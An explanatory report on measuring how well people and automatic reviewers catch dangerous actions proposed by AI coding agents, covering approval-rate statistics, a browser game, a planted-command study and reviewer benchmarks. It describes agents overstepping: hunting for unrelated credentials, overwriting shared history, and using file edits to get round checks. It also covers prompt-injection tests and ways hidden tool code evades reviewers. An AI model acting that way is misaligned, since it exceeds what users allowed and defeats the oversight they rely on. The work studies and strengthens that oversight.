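# Measuring how well people judge AI agents' action requests, using games and simulated approval tasks

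## Approval prompts and the decision being measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, change files and send data. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so many agents ask a person for permission before acting, using a message called an approval prompt. Researchers and AI companies have begun to measure how well people answer these prompts by tracking how often they reject harmful requests and how often they reject harmless ones. Most of this work concerns programming, where agents are used most. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions in traffic from the company's business customers. Much of the public data on approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a coding agent, Claude Code.

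A developer might ask Claude Code to repair a login page. The agent reads the project's files without a prompt, since reading inside the project needs no approval. When it then proposes a command, the software pauses and shows a box with the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" According to Anthropic's documentation, the developer can answer yes; yes, and don't ask again about this command; yes, and hand later approvals to a second model; or no. The command runs after any yes. A developer who answers no can type a reason, which the agent takes into account as it continues. A no without a reason ends the agent's turn.

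The developer presses yes. A little later the agent runs into an authentication error and proposes another command, one that searches the machine's settings files for other access keys. The box and the question look the same, but this time the right answer is no, because the keys may belong to an unrelated job and nobody told the agent to use them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that searched for spare credentials in this way, in an example adapted from the company's internal incident log.

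Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as watching an AI system's operation and intervening when needed. They add that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the person can spot them, and whether the available intervention works. An approval prompt combines watching and intervening in one keypress. The intervention mostly works, because a denied command does not run, so studies still need to measure whether people spot the danger. Even careful people can miss it. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

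### Four outcomes

Suppose someone has decided in advance which requests a person should deny. Those requests count as dangerous, and the rest as safe. A person can approve or deny either kind, so each answer has one of four outcomes. In the invented counts below, two developers each answer 1,000 prompts, of which 20 are dangerous.

| Outcome | Careful developer | Reflexive developer |
|---|---|---|
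| Denies a dangerous request (danger caught) | 18 | 1 |
| Allows a dangerous request (danger missed) | 2 | 19 |
| Allows a safe request | 968 | 951 |
| Denies a safe request (safe request blocked) | 12 | 29 |
| **Total allowed** | **970** | **970** |

The base rate is the share of all requests that are dangerous, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that the person denies, which is 18 of 20 (90%) for the careful developer and 1 of 20 (5%) for the reflexive one. The miss rate is the share of dangerous requests that the person approves. The false block rate is the share of safe requests that the person denies, which is 12 of 980 (about 1.2%) for the careful developer and 29 of 980 (about 3%) for the reflexive one. Because the catch rate leaves out safe requests, a person who denied every prompt would score 100% while making the agent useless.

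For that reason, psychologists separate two things that both affect the catch rate. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person tells dangerous requests from safe ones, regardless of how readily they deny requests in general. The criterion, written c, is how much suspicion the person needs before denying. A developer who reads about a leaked password might spend the day denying anything that looks odd. Her catch rate and false block rate would both rise because her criterion had changed, though her sensitivity might be the same. If the software instead began showing what a script would do before it ran, she might catch more dangerous commands without blocking more safe ones, which would be a gain in sensitivity. Analysts calculate both measures from the catch rate and the false block rate together. The reflexive developer in the table denies 5% of dangerous requests and 3% of safe ones,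 so he can barely tell them apart.

### What an approval rate leaves open

Both invented developers approved 97% of their prompts, a figure taken from real usage. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. In August its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%, without giving the period or the number of prompts. The company interprets this as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively, but acknowledges that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

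That concession matters more than it may appear to. The share of prompts that people deny breaks down like this:

share denied = (base rate × catch rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false block rate)

Usage records supply only the overall approval rate. If 2% of prompts are dangerous and people deny 3% of all prompts, the catch rate could be anything from zero to 100%. At that denial rate, the approval rate limits the possible catch rate only when more than 3% of prompts are dangerous. If 10% were dangerous, for example, people could have caught at most 30% of them, even if every prompt they denied was dangerous.

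The share of real approval prompts that are dangerous is probably low. Anthropic had Claude classify close to a million agent actions from its business customers, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That figure is a rough guide at best, because irreversible actions aren't necessarily dangerous, dangerous ones aren't necessarily irreversible, and a model did the grading. Claude Code also doesn't ask for approval of harmless steps such as reading project files, so the commands that reach a person should be riskier than the average action. If something like 1% of prompts were dangerous, a flawless reviewer would approve 99% of all prompts. The actual users approved 97%, so on that assumption they were denying too many.

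Anthropic also points to users' responses to plans, which Claude Code can propose before starting work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people are willing to say no to the software. But a developer can reject a safe plan because she would rather do the job differently, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure how many commands users should have rejected.

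Denials of single commands have the same ambiguity. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. A log of approvals and denials doesn't show whether a developer denied a command because they spotted a danger or because they changed their mind, and it records a missed danger as an ordinary approval.

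An approval rate combines people who read requests carefully with many who, by their own account, do not. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, from reading sensitive files to running destructive commands. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 practitioners about permission requests. They found that 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default, with some overlap between the answers.

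A third of the same respondents said they had become less careful over time. This is approval fatigue, a decline in the care people give to each prompt as they see more of them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes it as a general pattern alongside the 93% figure. But that figure is not evidence of fatigue, because a single average over all prompts can't show change over time. Even a rising approval rate could mean that people had correctly learned that the agent seldom proposes anything bad. The self-reports are better evidence, but they probably understate the problem, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher than a third.

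Grading past logs gives some evidence of how well people judge approval prompts. Anthropic had a model re-grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not requested was more than twice as common in manually approved sessions as in sessions where a second model did the approving. But the re-grading covered only sessions that already looked suspicious, and it did not count the dangerous prompts that people saw and rejected, so it cannot give a catch rate.

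### People who stop seeing prompts

Approval rates also cover only the prompts that still appear, and many users have arranged to see fewer. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which lets the agent run any command matching a pattern without asking. Some of these rules are very broad, with 5% allowing any shell command and another 43% allowing whole programming languages such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can contain almost anything. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. In addition, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed.

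A developer who exempts `npm test` in a project she knows has made a reasonable decision once, but the 62% includes her along with people who switched everything off. Some experienced users also seem to watch for trouble instead of checking each step. Anthropic found that newer users let everything run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the 750th session, but that interruptions also rose, from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%.

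Others are worn down by the number of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 of the reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval ends badly.

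The two Anthropic figures are hard to compare because users can opt out of prompts. Exempting routine commands removes easy approvals from the count, and when habitual clickers bypass prompts altogether, the remaining users should be pickier. Both effects should lower the approval rate, yet it rose from 93% to 97%. More careless clicking would explain the rise, but so would a better model that proposes fewer bad commands, or a change in how the company counted.

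Companies now offer an automatic reviewer for people who want fewer interruptions but still want some checks. The reviewer is a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Claude Code's version is called auto mode, and Anthropic described how it works in March. A fast first pass gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the case in a second pass before deciding. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's own commentary so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to allow an action. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the person.

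An automatic reviewer makes the same two kinds of error as a human one. In Anthropic's tests in March, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. The 17% is a loose estimate because it is based on only 52 cases. Anthropic said that whether it is acceptable depends on the comparison. The reviewer is a large improvement for someone who had switched prompts off, but arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully. An approval rate doesn't show which of these describes the typical user.

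Users already face this choice in practice. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from two companies and found that they often left users to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer with little transparency or user control.

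### Requests with known answers

To measure how well people judge an agent's requests, researchers must show them requests whose right answer is already known. There are three main ways to do this. In a browser game, such as the one behind scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players allow or deny a rapid series of commands that the designer has already sorted into dangerous and safe. In a planted-request study, people do what looks like ordinary coding work with an agent, and partway through the researchers replace one approval prompt with a dangerous one. Anthropic commissioned a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers. In a supervised agent session, people oversee a simulated agent through a whole job while it starts on things they never asked for, and the researchers record which of those actions they block. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve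 Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses this approach.

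## Running a public browser game: "Continue? Y/N"

"Continue? Y/N", the game behind scalex.dev's figures, lasts 60 seconds. Its maker, Alex Wauters, posting as Wirbelwind, announced it on 28 May 2026 on Hacker News, a discussion forum for programmers (*Continue?*, 2026). *Issue #11* (2026) of the HN Arcade, a newsletter about games posted to the forum, named it the runaway hit of the week. *Permission Fatigue*, an article on the German site drweb.de, recommended it to readers as a self-test. Wauters published the results in August and warned that this was a game, not an academic study. Anyone planning a similar game can learn a lot from it, because players publicly pointed out many of its faults and Wauters fixed some of them while data was still coming in.

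### A round, step by step

The player supervises an imaginary coding agent. The screen imitates Claude Code's terminal, with a log of what the agent has just said and done above an approval prompt for a single command. For the command `npm run analyze`, the agent explains that it will run the bundle analyzer, a tool that measures the size of a web project's files, and that the project already has it set up. The log also shows the script that the command will run, and the second half of that script sends the results to an outside web address. The command looks routine on its own, and most players approved it, although the log contained enough information to justify denying it.

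The player answers yes or no to each command. Correct answers add to the score, while a mistake costs points and can freeze the game for a couple of seconds. Approving a dangerous command triggers a pop-up, and denying too many safe ones triggers an "overblock" warning. When the minute is up, the player sees a score, the number of dangers caught, a title such as "Security-Conscious Engineer" and a line of text to share. *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, the Scale X post that introduces the game, gives a median score of 350 and says 2,800 puts a player in the top 5%.

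Players can only answer yes or no. A developer at work could open a file or check which folder a command will run in, but a player who is unsure has to guess. One commenter in Wirbelwind's thread declined deletions because the prompt didn't show the current folder. Another thought the commands jumped between contexts too much to resemble real work. He suggested grouping them into packs, so that a long run of harmless edits might lead up to a request to publish a package.

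In *The Monitor*, another 60-second browser game, players watch a stream of agent actions and click on any that look suspicious. A player who does nothing misses every suspicious action, whereas Wauters's game requires an answer to each prompt. *The Monitor* is therefore closer to overseeing an agent that runs without asking. It also asks players how confident they are that they caught everything, then shows them the gap between that confidence and their actual detection rate. Wauters reports no such measure, though one extra question would have shown whether his players knew they had missed something.

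### What the headline figures mean

Wauters counts over 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, so players had good reason to be suspicious. According to scalex.dev, the average player missed one in three dangerous commands, 35.2% of players caught them all, and 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved every command, and 32.9% of sessions ended with a negative score.

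Dividing the decisions by the runs gives about ten decisions per run, three or four of them about dangerous commands. That is very little to judge one person on. Suppose a player has a fixed chance of catching each danger. The chance of a perfect record is then that number multiplied by itself once for each danger shown:

| Chance of catching each danger | Perfect record with 3 dangers | With 4 dangers | With 8 dangers |
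|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 66% | 29% | 19% | 4% |
| 90% | 73% | 66% | 43% |

If every player had the same two-in-three chance of catching each danger, between 20% and 30% of typical runs would still have caught every danger. The 35.2% that Wauters observed isn't far above that, and it includes people who blocked everything. So it doesn't show that a third of the players were reliable.

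Two players in Wirbelwind's thread caught every danger they faced, but one faced three and the other eight. The second record is much stronger evidence of skill. Someone who catches 37% of dangers in the long run will still catch all three about one time in twenty. To catch all eight that often, a player needs a long-run catch rate of about 69%.

The "one in three" is harder to interpret. Wauters reports a "mean accuracy" of 66.3%. Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are correct, including those about safe commands, but he equates it with missing a third of the threats, so he presumably means the catch rate, the share of threats that players caught. Even then, he could have calculated it in two ways, by averaging the rates from each run or by pooling every dangerous decision into a single rate. If one player catches 3 of 3 threats in a run and another catches 4 of 8, averaging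 the two runs gives 75%, but pooling them gives 7 of 11, or 64%.

His other figures suggest that he averaged over runs. He gives miss rates for four categories of danger, from 11.7% for obviously destructive commands to 35.0% for commands that go beyond the project, such as reading stored passwords. A pooled miss rate has to be a weighted average of those four. It could be 33.7% only if destructive commands made up at most about 6% of the dangers shown, and even that would require every other danger to belong to the most-missed category. An average over runs could easily be higher than the pooled rate. Because of the freezes, players who make many mistakes see fewer commands, so pooling gives them less weight. It gives more weight to people who rapidly deny everything, who see many dangers and miss none.

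If 66.3% is an average over runs, the average miss rate is 33.7%, and the 7% who approved everything account for 7 of those percentage points. Without them, the average miss rate would be about 29%.

The 20.8% is similarly ambiguous. It most naturally means a share of all players, in which case about six in ten perfect records came without heavy overblocking. But it could also mean a share of the players with perfect records, which would be only 7% of everyone. The limit of one in five is also crude for such short runs. A typical run has six or seven safe commands, so a player could block only one and still qualify. Wauters also switches between players, sessions and runs, although one person can produce many runs.

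A bigger gap is that Wauters reports the false block rate for only three frequently blocked commands, not for the whole game. Without the overall rate, we can't tell how much of the 66% reflects sensitivity and how much reflects a general readiness to deny.

### How players beat the scoring

Less than three and a half hours after the announcement, a player reported scoring 6,711 by denying every request, more than twice the score that Wauters later gave as the threshold for the top 5%. Others did the same, and the game gave them the title "Security-Conscious Engineer". One player noted that the overblock warning was near the bottom of a screen that otherwise looked like a win. He had also tried approving everything, but the pop-ups slowed him down. That evening Wirbelwind replied that he had weakened the tactic and given it its own title, which the August results list as "Human Bottleneck".

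A little arithmetic before launch would have exposed the flaw. With about a third of commands dangerous, someone who denies everything is wrong about twice as often as right. For that strategy to gain points, catching a danger must have earned at least twice as many points, including any bonuses, as blocking a safe command lost. Designers can check a scoring rule by calculating the scores for denying everything and for approving everything, since both should lose points. Suppose a caught danger earns 10 points, an approved safe command earns 3, and either kind of mistake loses 6. With 34% of commands dangerous, denying everything loses about 0.6 points per command and approving everything loses about 0.06, so players can't improve either score by rushing through more commands. A player who catches 90% of dangers and blocks 10% of safe commands gains about 4.2 points per command.

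The flaw affected players' behaviour as well as the leaderboard, because points influence how suspicious people choose to be. Before the fix, the game rewarded people for denying as much as possible, so a high catch rate from those hours might reflect only the incentive. The fix reduced this problem but didn't remove it. Shortly afterwards, one player reported finishing in the top 18% by denying anything that didn't look safe at a glance. Wauters excluded the players who blocked everything when making one graph, which shows misses rising towards the end of a run, but the headline 35.2% still includes them.

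He also changed the commands themselves. One player objected that `npm install`, which the game treated as safe, can bring in software that nobody has checked. Wauters replaced it with `npm ci`, which installs only the versions already on record. The next morning he accepted another player's doubts about a command that changes where a project gets its packages, and said he was moving it to a dangerous category. Yet the August results on scalex.dev list that command among the safe ones that players wrongly blocked. He may never have made the change, or he may have reversed it later. If the label did change partway through, the same denial counted as a mistake for some players and as correct for others.

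Wauters says he added the statistics only after the game had attracted attention. He doesn't give a date, so some of the figures may leave out the earliest runs. Those runs would have been the most useful, because the first players hadn't yet seen the forum discuss the answers.

Some of the scores didn't come from playing the game. Scale X mentions scores such as 92,573, from people who claimed to have reviewed 465 commands in 60 seconds, nearly eight a second. They had sent their results straight to the server, which evidently accepted any score it received. A few entries like these barely affect a median, but they could badly distort an average. They are also easy to spot, whereas a plausible forged score for twelve commands would look like any other player's. Wauters doesn't say what he did to filter the data.

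Honest players also distort the results when they replay the game, which the scoreboard encourages. The game tells players about their mistakes and draws its dangers from a list of 37. If it picks three or four at random for each run, a player will have seen nearly two thirds of the list after ten runs. The published results count plays without separating first attempts from later ones, so some of the catches will come from players remembering the answer.

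### What a game is good for

The game still collected about 139,000 decisions on dangerous commands from volunteers. Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, at one planted request each, would yield about a thousand such decisions.

That volume does little to improve the estimate of the overall catch rate. Random error there is well under one percentage point, while including or excluding the people who approved everything moves the average by about five. The volume is far more useful for comparing commands, because the 37 dangerous ones received an average of almost 3,800 decisions each, enough to estimate a miss rate to within about two percentage points. If players miss one command ten points more often than another, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

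Such comparisons also remain useful despite many of the game's faults. Players who expect danger, or who deny everything, raise the catch rate for all the commands, so the ranking of commands by catch rate should change less than the rates themselves. The ranking can still change somewhat because some players don't know JavaScript, the programming language behind many of the commands. One player complained that the game made little sense to such people, and they would do worse on those commands than on an obvious deletion.

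A game therefore works well as a first stage. Researchers could try out fifty candidate requests on the public, then use a few that people often miss in a slower and more expensive study. They could also compare designs by randomly assigning half the players to see a prompt that spells out what a script will do, and the other half to see only the command. Random assignment would keep this comparison fair even if the players were unusually alert.

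### Safeguards to build in before launch

Anyone running such a game should freeze the commands, labels and scoring rules before collecting data, give that set a version number, and have the server store the number with every decision. Players will still find mistakes, which the designer can correct in a new version, analysing the data from each version separately. A trial with a few dozen people beforehand would catch many of these problems. Hacker News readers found the scoring flaw and two questionable labels in less than a day.

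The game should also assign a random identifier to each browser and another to each run. Analysts can then base the main results on first attempts and use later attempts to see how much people learn. Someone who switches from a laptop to a phone will look like a new player, so the game should ask all players at the start whether they have played before.

The server, not the player's browser, should choose the commands, hold the correct answers, time each reply and calculate the score. Cheaters then couldn't make up a score and would have to answer the commands the server sent. Programs could still play, but many could be detected because they would reply faster than anyone can read. The designer should decide before launch what kinds of runs to exclude, and report the results with and without them.

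Once data collection ends, the designer should publish every command with its log text, its label, the reason for the label, how often players saw it, and how often they denied it. Publishing the list earlier would give players the answers. If the designer also publishes the individual decisions, with anonymized identifiers, readers can calculate the catch rate either way, calculate the missing false block rate, and apply their own labels to commands they dispute.

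## Planting one dangerous request in a work session

In a planted-request study, participants work on a coding task without knowing that one of the agent's requests is a dangerous one planted as a test, whereas people who play "Continue? Y/N" know they are looking for bad commands. The main example is the test that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code.

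The method is older than coding agents. *Harder to Ignore?*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, describes a 2013 experiment in which people answered the same pop-up message until they were used to it. The researchers then changed the text in one part of the message and measured whether people noticed. The paper calls that experiment artificial. Anthropic's version placed the changed message in the middle of a coding job.

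### The test and its results

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study, not on their own code. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage. Anthropic also measured how many of the same commands auto mode would block.

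The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Allowing for sampling error, the rate for testers like these is probably between 11.6% and 15.8%. The testers blocked about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. Those two counts are enough to fill in the rest of the table:

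| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester allowed** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If commands had run only when both the person and auto mode allowed them, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. A person deciding independently would have caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

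The testers blocked only 6 of the commands that auto mode missed. If they had been as likely to block these as any other command, they would have blocked about 16, and a difference that large would rarely occur by chance. The most likely explanation is that some commands looked less dangerous than others to both people and the model. Some may even have been defensible in context, but nobody outside the study can check this because Anthropic hasn't published the commands.

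### How far to trust the two figures

The comparison between people and auto mode has several strengths. Both judged identical commands, so the gap can't come from one side getting harder ones. The testers had a job to do, and one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary prompts is much closer to real work than a game in which a third of the commands are dangerous. Concealing the aim kept testers from hunting for the bad command, though it also raises ethical questions. With over a thousand people, and disagreements between people and auto mode split 800 to 6, luck is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

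The 13.6% figure is much less reliable as an estimate of how well people judge approval prompts, because Anthropic doesn't report the testers' false block rate, meaning how often they denied ordinary prompts. If that rate was 1%, they were almost fourteen times as likely to deny the dangerous prompt, and most of those who denied it had probably noticed something wrong. A rate of 10% would mean they could hardly tell the dangerous prompt from ordinary ones. Anthropic may already have the data to calculate this rate, since some testers had answered at least 50 prompts before the planted one.

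Anthropic gives no false block rate for auto mode in this study either. Its March figure of 0.4% suggests that auto mode rarely blocks ordinary actions, but that figure comes from an earlier version, tested on Anthropic employees' everyday commands.

Some testers may also have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway, because the files weren't theirs and a denial might have held up a job they wanted to finish. *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* lists this among the difficulties of studying security behaviour, since people take risks in a laboratory that they would be less likely to take in everyday life. This would explain the whole gap only if 794 of the 910 testers who approved the command (87%) had recognised the danger, which seems far too many. But if only one in five of the 910 had recognised it, the share of all testers who did so would be 31%, more than double the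 published catch rate. Being under evaluation could have had the opposite effect, by making people more careful than they are at their own desks.

It also isn't clear who these people were. Anthropic's text calls them "paid professional testers", but the caption on its chart calls them "paid developers", according to a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison. Software testers may rarely use a command line, and someone who can't read a command is unlikely to spot what is wrong with it.

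Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it planted, which particularly affects auto mode's 89%. If there were only nine, each shown to 117 testers, auto mode could have scored almost exactly 89% by blocking eight of them every time and missing the ninth every time. The 1,053 testers would then provide a lot of evidence about people, but very little about how auto mode handles commands outside those nine.

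Reading times are also missing, and they would help separate testers who studied the command from those who pressed yes at once. Nor is there any account of what happened to testers who chose "don't ask again" on an earlier prompt, an option Claude Code normally offers. Depending on how the vendor set up the software, some of these testers might never have seen the planted request, or it might have stood out as their first prompt in a while.

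Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product. It made auto mode the default on three paid plans in August, and by November the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) listed it as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. A company making such a change has little reason to publish a test that its product loses. Yet in the same announcement, Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice makes sense only if a careful reviewer does far better than the average tester in this study, which is plausible, but the study didn't measure it.

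### Auto mode's score on other tests

Auto mode's miss rate was 11% in this study, compared with the 17% that Anthropic reported in March, but the difference may not be a real improvement. The March test had only 52 actions, so the true rate then could have been anywhere from 9% to 30%.

The two tests also contained different kinds of danger. The 52 actions came from sessions at Anthropic in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode had correctly identified the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. When researchers swap a dangerous command into an unrelated task, the user has probably made no request that auto mode could mistake for permission,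 so planted commands may be unusually easy for it to catch.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made this part hard. They wrote 128 prompts for tasks in running and deploying software. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left open exactly what the agent should act on, how far the effects could spread, or how risky the action was. They then compared auto mode's decisions on 253 actions with answers fixed in advance.

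| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Commands planted in the tester study (Anthropic, August) | 11% of 1,053 | Not published |
| Real overstepping by agents (Anthropic, March) | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
| Artificial attempts to leak data (Anthropic, March) | 5.7% of 1,000 | Same 0.4% |
| Ambiguous tasks, all 253 actions (Ji and colleagues) | 81.0% | Not given |
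| Ambiguous tasks, the 160 actions the model checked (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Of the actions that the model checked, auto mode blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart. The model didn't check the other 93 actions, because auto mode lets agents edit files inside a project without review. Agents used such edits to get the same result when the command-line tool they expected wasn't available. Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's, because the two workloads are so different.

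People might do better than auto mode on these ambiguous tasks. A developer who asks an agent to clean up old branches knows which branches she meant, while auto mode has to infer it from her messages. Anthropic's testers didn't have this advantage because the planted command was unrelated to anything they wanted.

A command can also hide its danger completely. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests, using a tool that actually steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. They used auto mode's own rules and two-stage check, but with an OpenAI model making the decisions, so their figures don't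 measure the product as Anthropic ships it. The file was still damaged in 62.7% of the tasks. This fell to 6.9% when they replaced the check with one that first ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and showed the same model what had changed. The model didn't have that information in the original check, and a person looking at the same approval prompt wouldn't have it either.

Deciding what counts as dangerous can move a score just as much. OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer caught 99.3% of artificial attacks in which hidden instructions told the agent to run hostile code, leak secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when the researchers included attacks that deleted or tampered with data. They explain that when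 the reviewer allowed one of the added attacks, it was mostly because it rated the attack as not serious enough to block, and they often agreed with that rating. If they were right, some of the recorded misses were labeling errors.

Their figure for safe actions has a different weakness because it relies on users' approvals being correct. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had also approved. If people approve dangerous commands as readily as Anthropic's testers did, the reviewer and the user will both have been wrong in some of those cases.

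Anthropic's August announcement describes two more tests by outside firms. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real use. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack Claude models with instructions hidden in material the models read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. But the models resisted all but 0.09% of attempts with permission checks switched off, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop.

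### Adding a harmless swap

A tester who denies a planted command may have recognised the danger or may only have found the command out of place. Anthropic's design can't separate these reactions, because every command it swapped in was dangerous. Giving some testers a harmless command that is just as unexpected would help separate them. If 14% of testers deny the dangerous command and 12% deny the harmless one, nearly all the denials are a reaction to the surprise. If only 2% deny the harmless one, most of those who denied the dangerous command had recognised the danger.

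Psychologists use a similar control to study inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something unexpected because they are concentrating on something else. Each participant can be surprised only once, so no single participant can supply both a catch rate and a false alarm rate. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, the researchers showed the unexpected object to only two thirds or three quarters of the participants, then asked everyone whether they had noticed anything unusual. This gave them both rates for the group as a whole, from which they could calculate its sensitivity and criterion, and an approval study can use the same method.

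The harmless command should resemble the dangerous one as closely as possible. For example, `rm -rf ~/` deletes everything in the user's home folder, while `rm -rf build/` deletes only a project's build folder, which is harmless if the project can regenerate it. Wu, Chen and colleagues paired each dangerous task with a "safe twin" that had the same files, request and command, and differed only in the code inside the tool. This works well for testing reviewers that can inspect what a command does. In a study of people, the difference has to appear in the prompt or in a file they can open, because otherwise even a perfect reader would have to guess.

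### Steps for running the study

1. Build a disposable project with a task that produces a few dozen genuine approval prompts. Turn off "don't ask again" and any way of skipping prompts, so that everyone reaches the planted request.

2. Prepare several dangerous commands that could plausibly come up during the task, and a harmless twin for each. With only one or two commands, the result may depend mostly on which ones the researchers happened to choose.

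3. Before each session, randomly choose the command, whether the participant sees the dangerous or the harmless version, and when it appears. Giving two thirds of participants the dangerous version is a reasonable split. With 1,053 people and denial rates of 14% and 5%, the difference would be 9 percentage points, give or take about 3.4.

4. Change the text on the screen and nothing else that runs. If the participant approves, the software should carry out the agent's original, harmless command. Change the description above the command as well, because "Run the test suite" above a command that deletes a folder would give participants a clue that a real prompt might not contain.

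5. Record the answer to every prompt, how long it was on the screen, and whether the participant opened any files before answering. The ordinary prompts show how readily each person denies requests in general.

6. Stop the task soon after the planted request, before the output gives the swap away. Ask participants whether they noticed anything unusual, and put the same question to those who saw the harmless version. In the inattentional blindness experiments, people leaned towards answering no whether or not there had been anything to see, so a no doesn't prove that someone missed it.

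7. Show the planted command again, with nothing else to do, and ask whether it would be safe to run on the participant's own computer and why. *Does hunger promote the detection of foods?* describes a comparable check. People who had been judging the lengths of lines while an unexpected object appeared later saw the object again, with instructions to ignore the lines and watch the whole screen. In an approval study, someone who now recognises the danger probably overlooked it during the task or didn't care, and the reading time and their explanation may show which. Someone who still calls the command safe lacks the knowledge to judge it, and more attention wouldn't have helped. Then explain the real purpose of the study.

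8. Give the automatic reviewer the dangerous and harmless commands, with the same session history that each participant had. Run each case several times, because a model can answer differently on a second attempt.

9. Publish the commands, along with how often people and the reviewer blocked each version. Include the paired counts, so that readers can see which of the reviewer's mistakes a person would have caught.

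## Watching people supervise a whole agent session

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology firm a task in which an agent works out how much a family that visits the Seattle Aquarium four times a year would save by buying annual passes. In six of the runs, the agent couldn't find the price for one of the children on the website, so it estimated the price. It never proposed a dangerous command, but the saving it reported was wrong, and a user could only discover why by following the agent's steps or going back through them afterwards. Three people noticed the estimate, and none of them reached the right figure.

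In a supervised session, the participant watches an agent do a job, or reviews the job afterwards, and has to notice a fault in the steps or the result. In some versions, such as the study of user-authored permission policies, the participant still makes a decision about each action. In others, the participant gets no signal that a decision is needed.

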